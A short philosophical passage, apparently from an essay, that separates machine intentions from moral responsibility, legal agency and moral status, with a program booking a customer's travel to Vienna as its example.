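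Even if a machine had intentions, it wouldn't follow that it was responsible for what it did. Keshet leaves responsibility with the people and institutions that design and use such systems, a view that is compatible with the systems having intentions. Fourie separates moral agency from legal agency, which is the power to create or change rights and duties by acting. A corporation has legal agency, whether or not it has motives of its own, while a young child has intentions but can't generally make a contract. A legislature could make machines legally liable without settling whether they have intentions, and a machine that has intentions might still have no legal standing.

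Moral status is a separate question, because it may depend on whether a being can feel anything. Freire and colleagues note that people judge minds along two dimensions, agency and experience, and that competent agency does not imply any experience. A program could intend to get a customer to Vienna, and try three airlines to do it, without caring whether she arrives.
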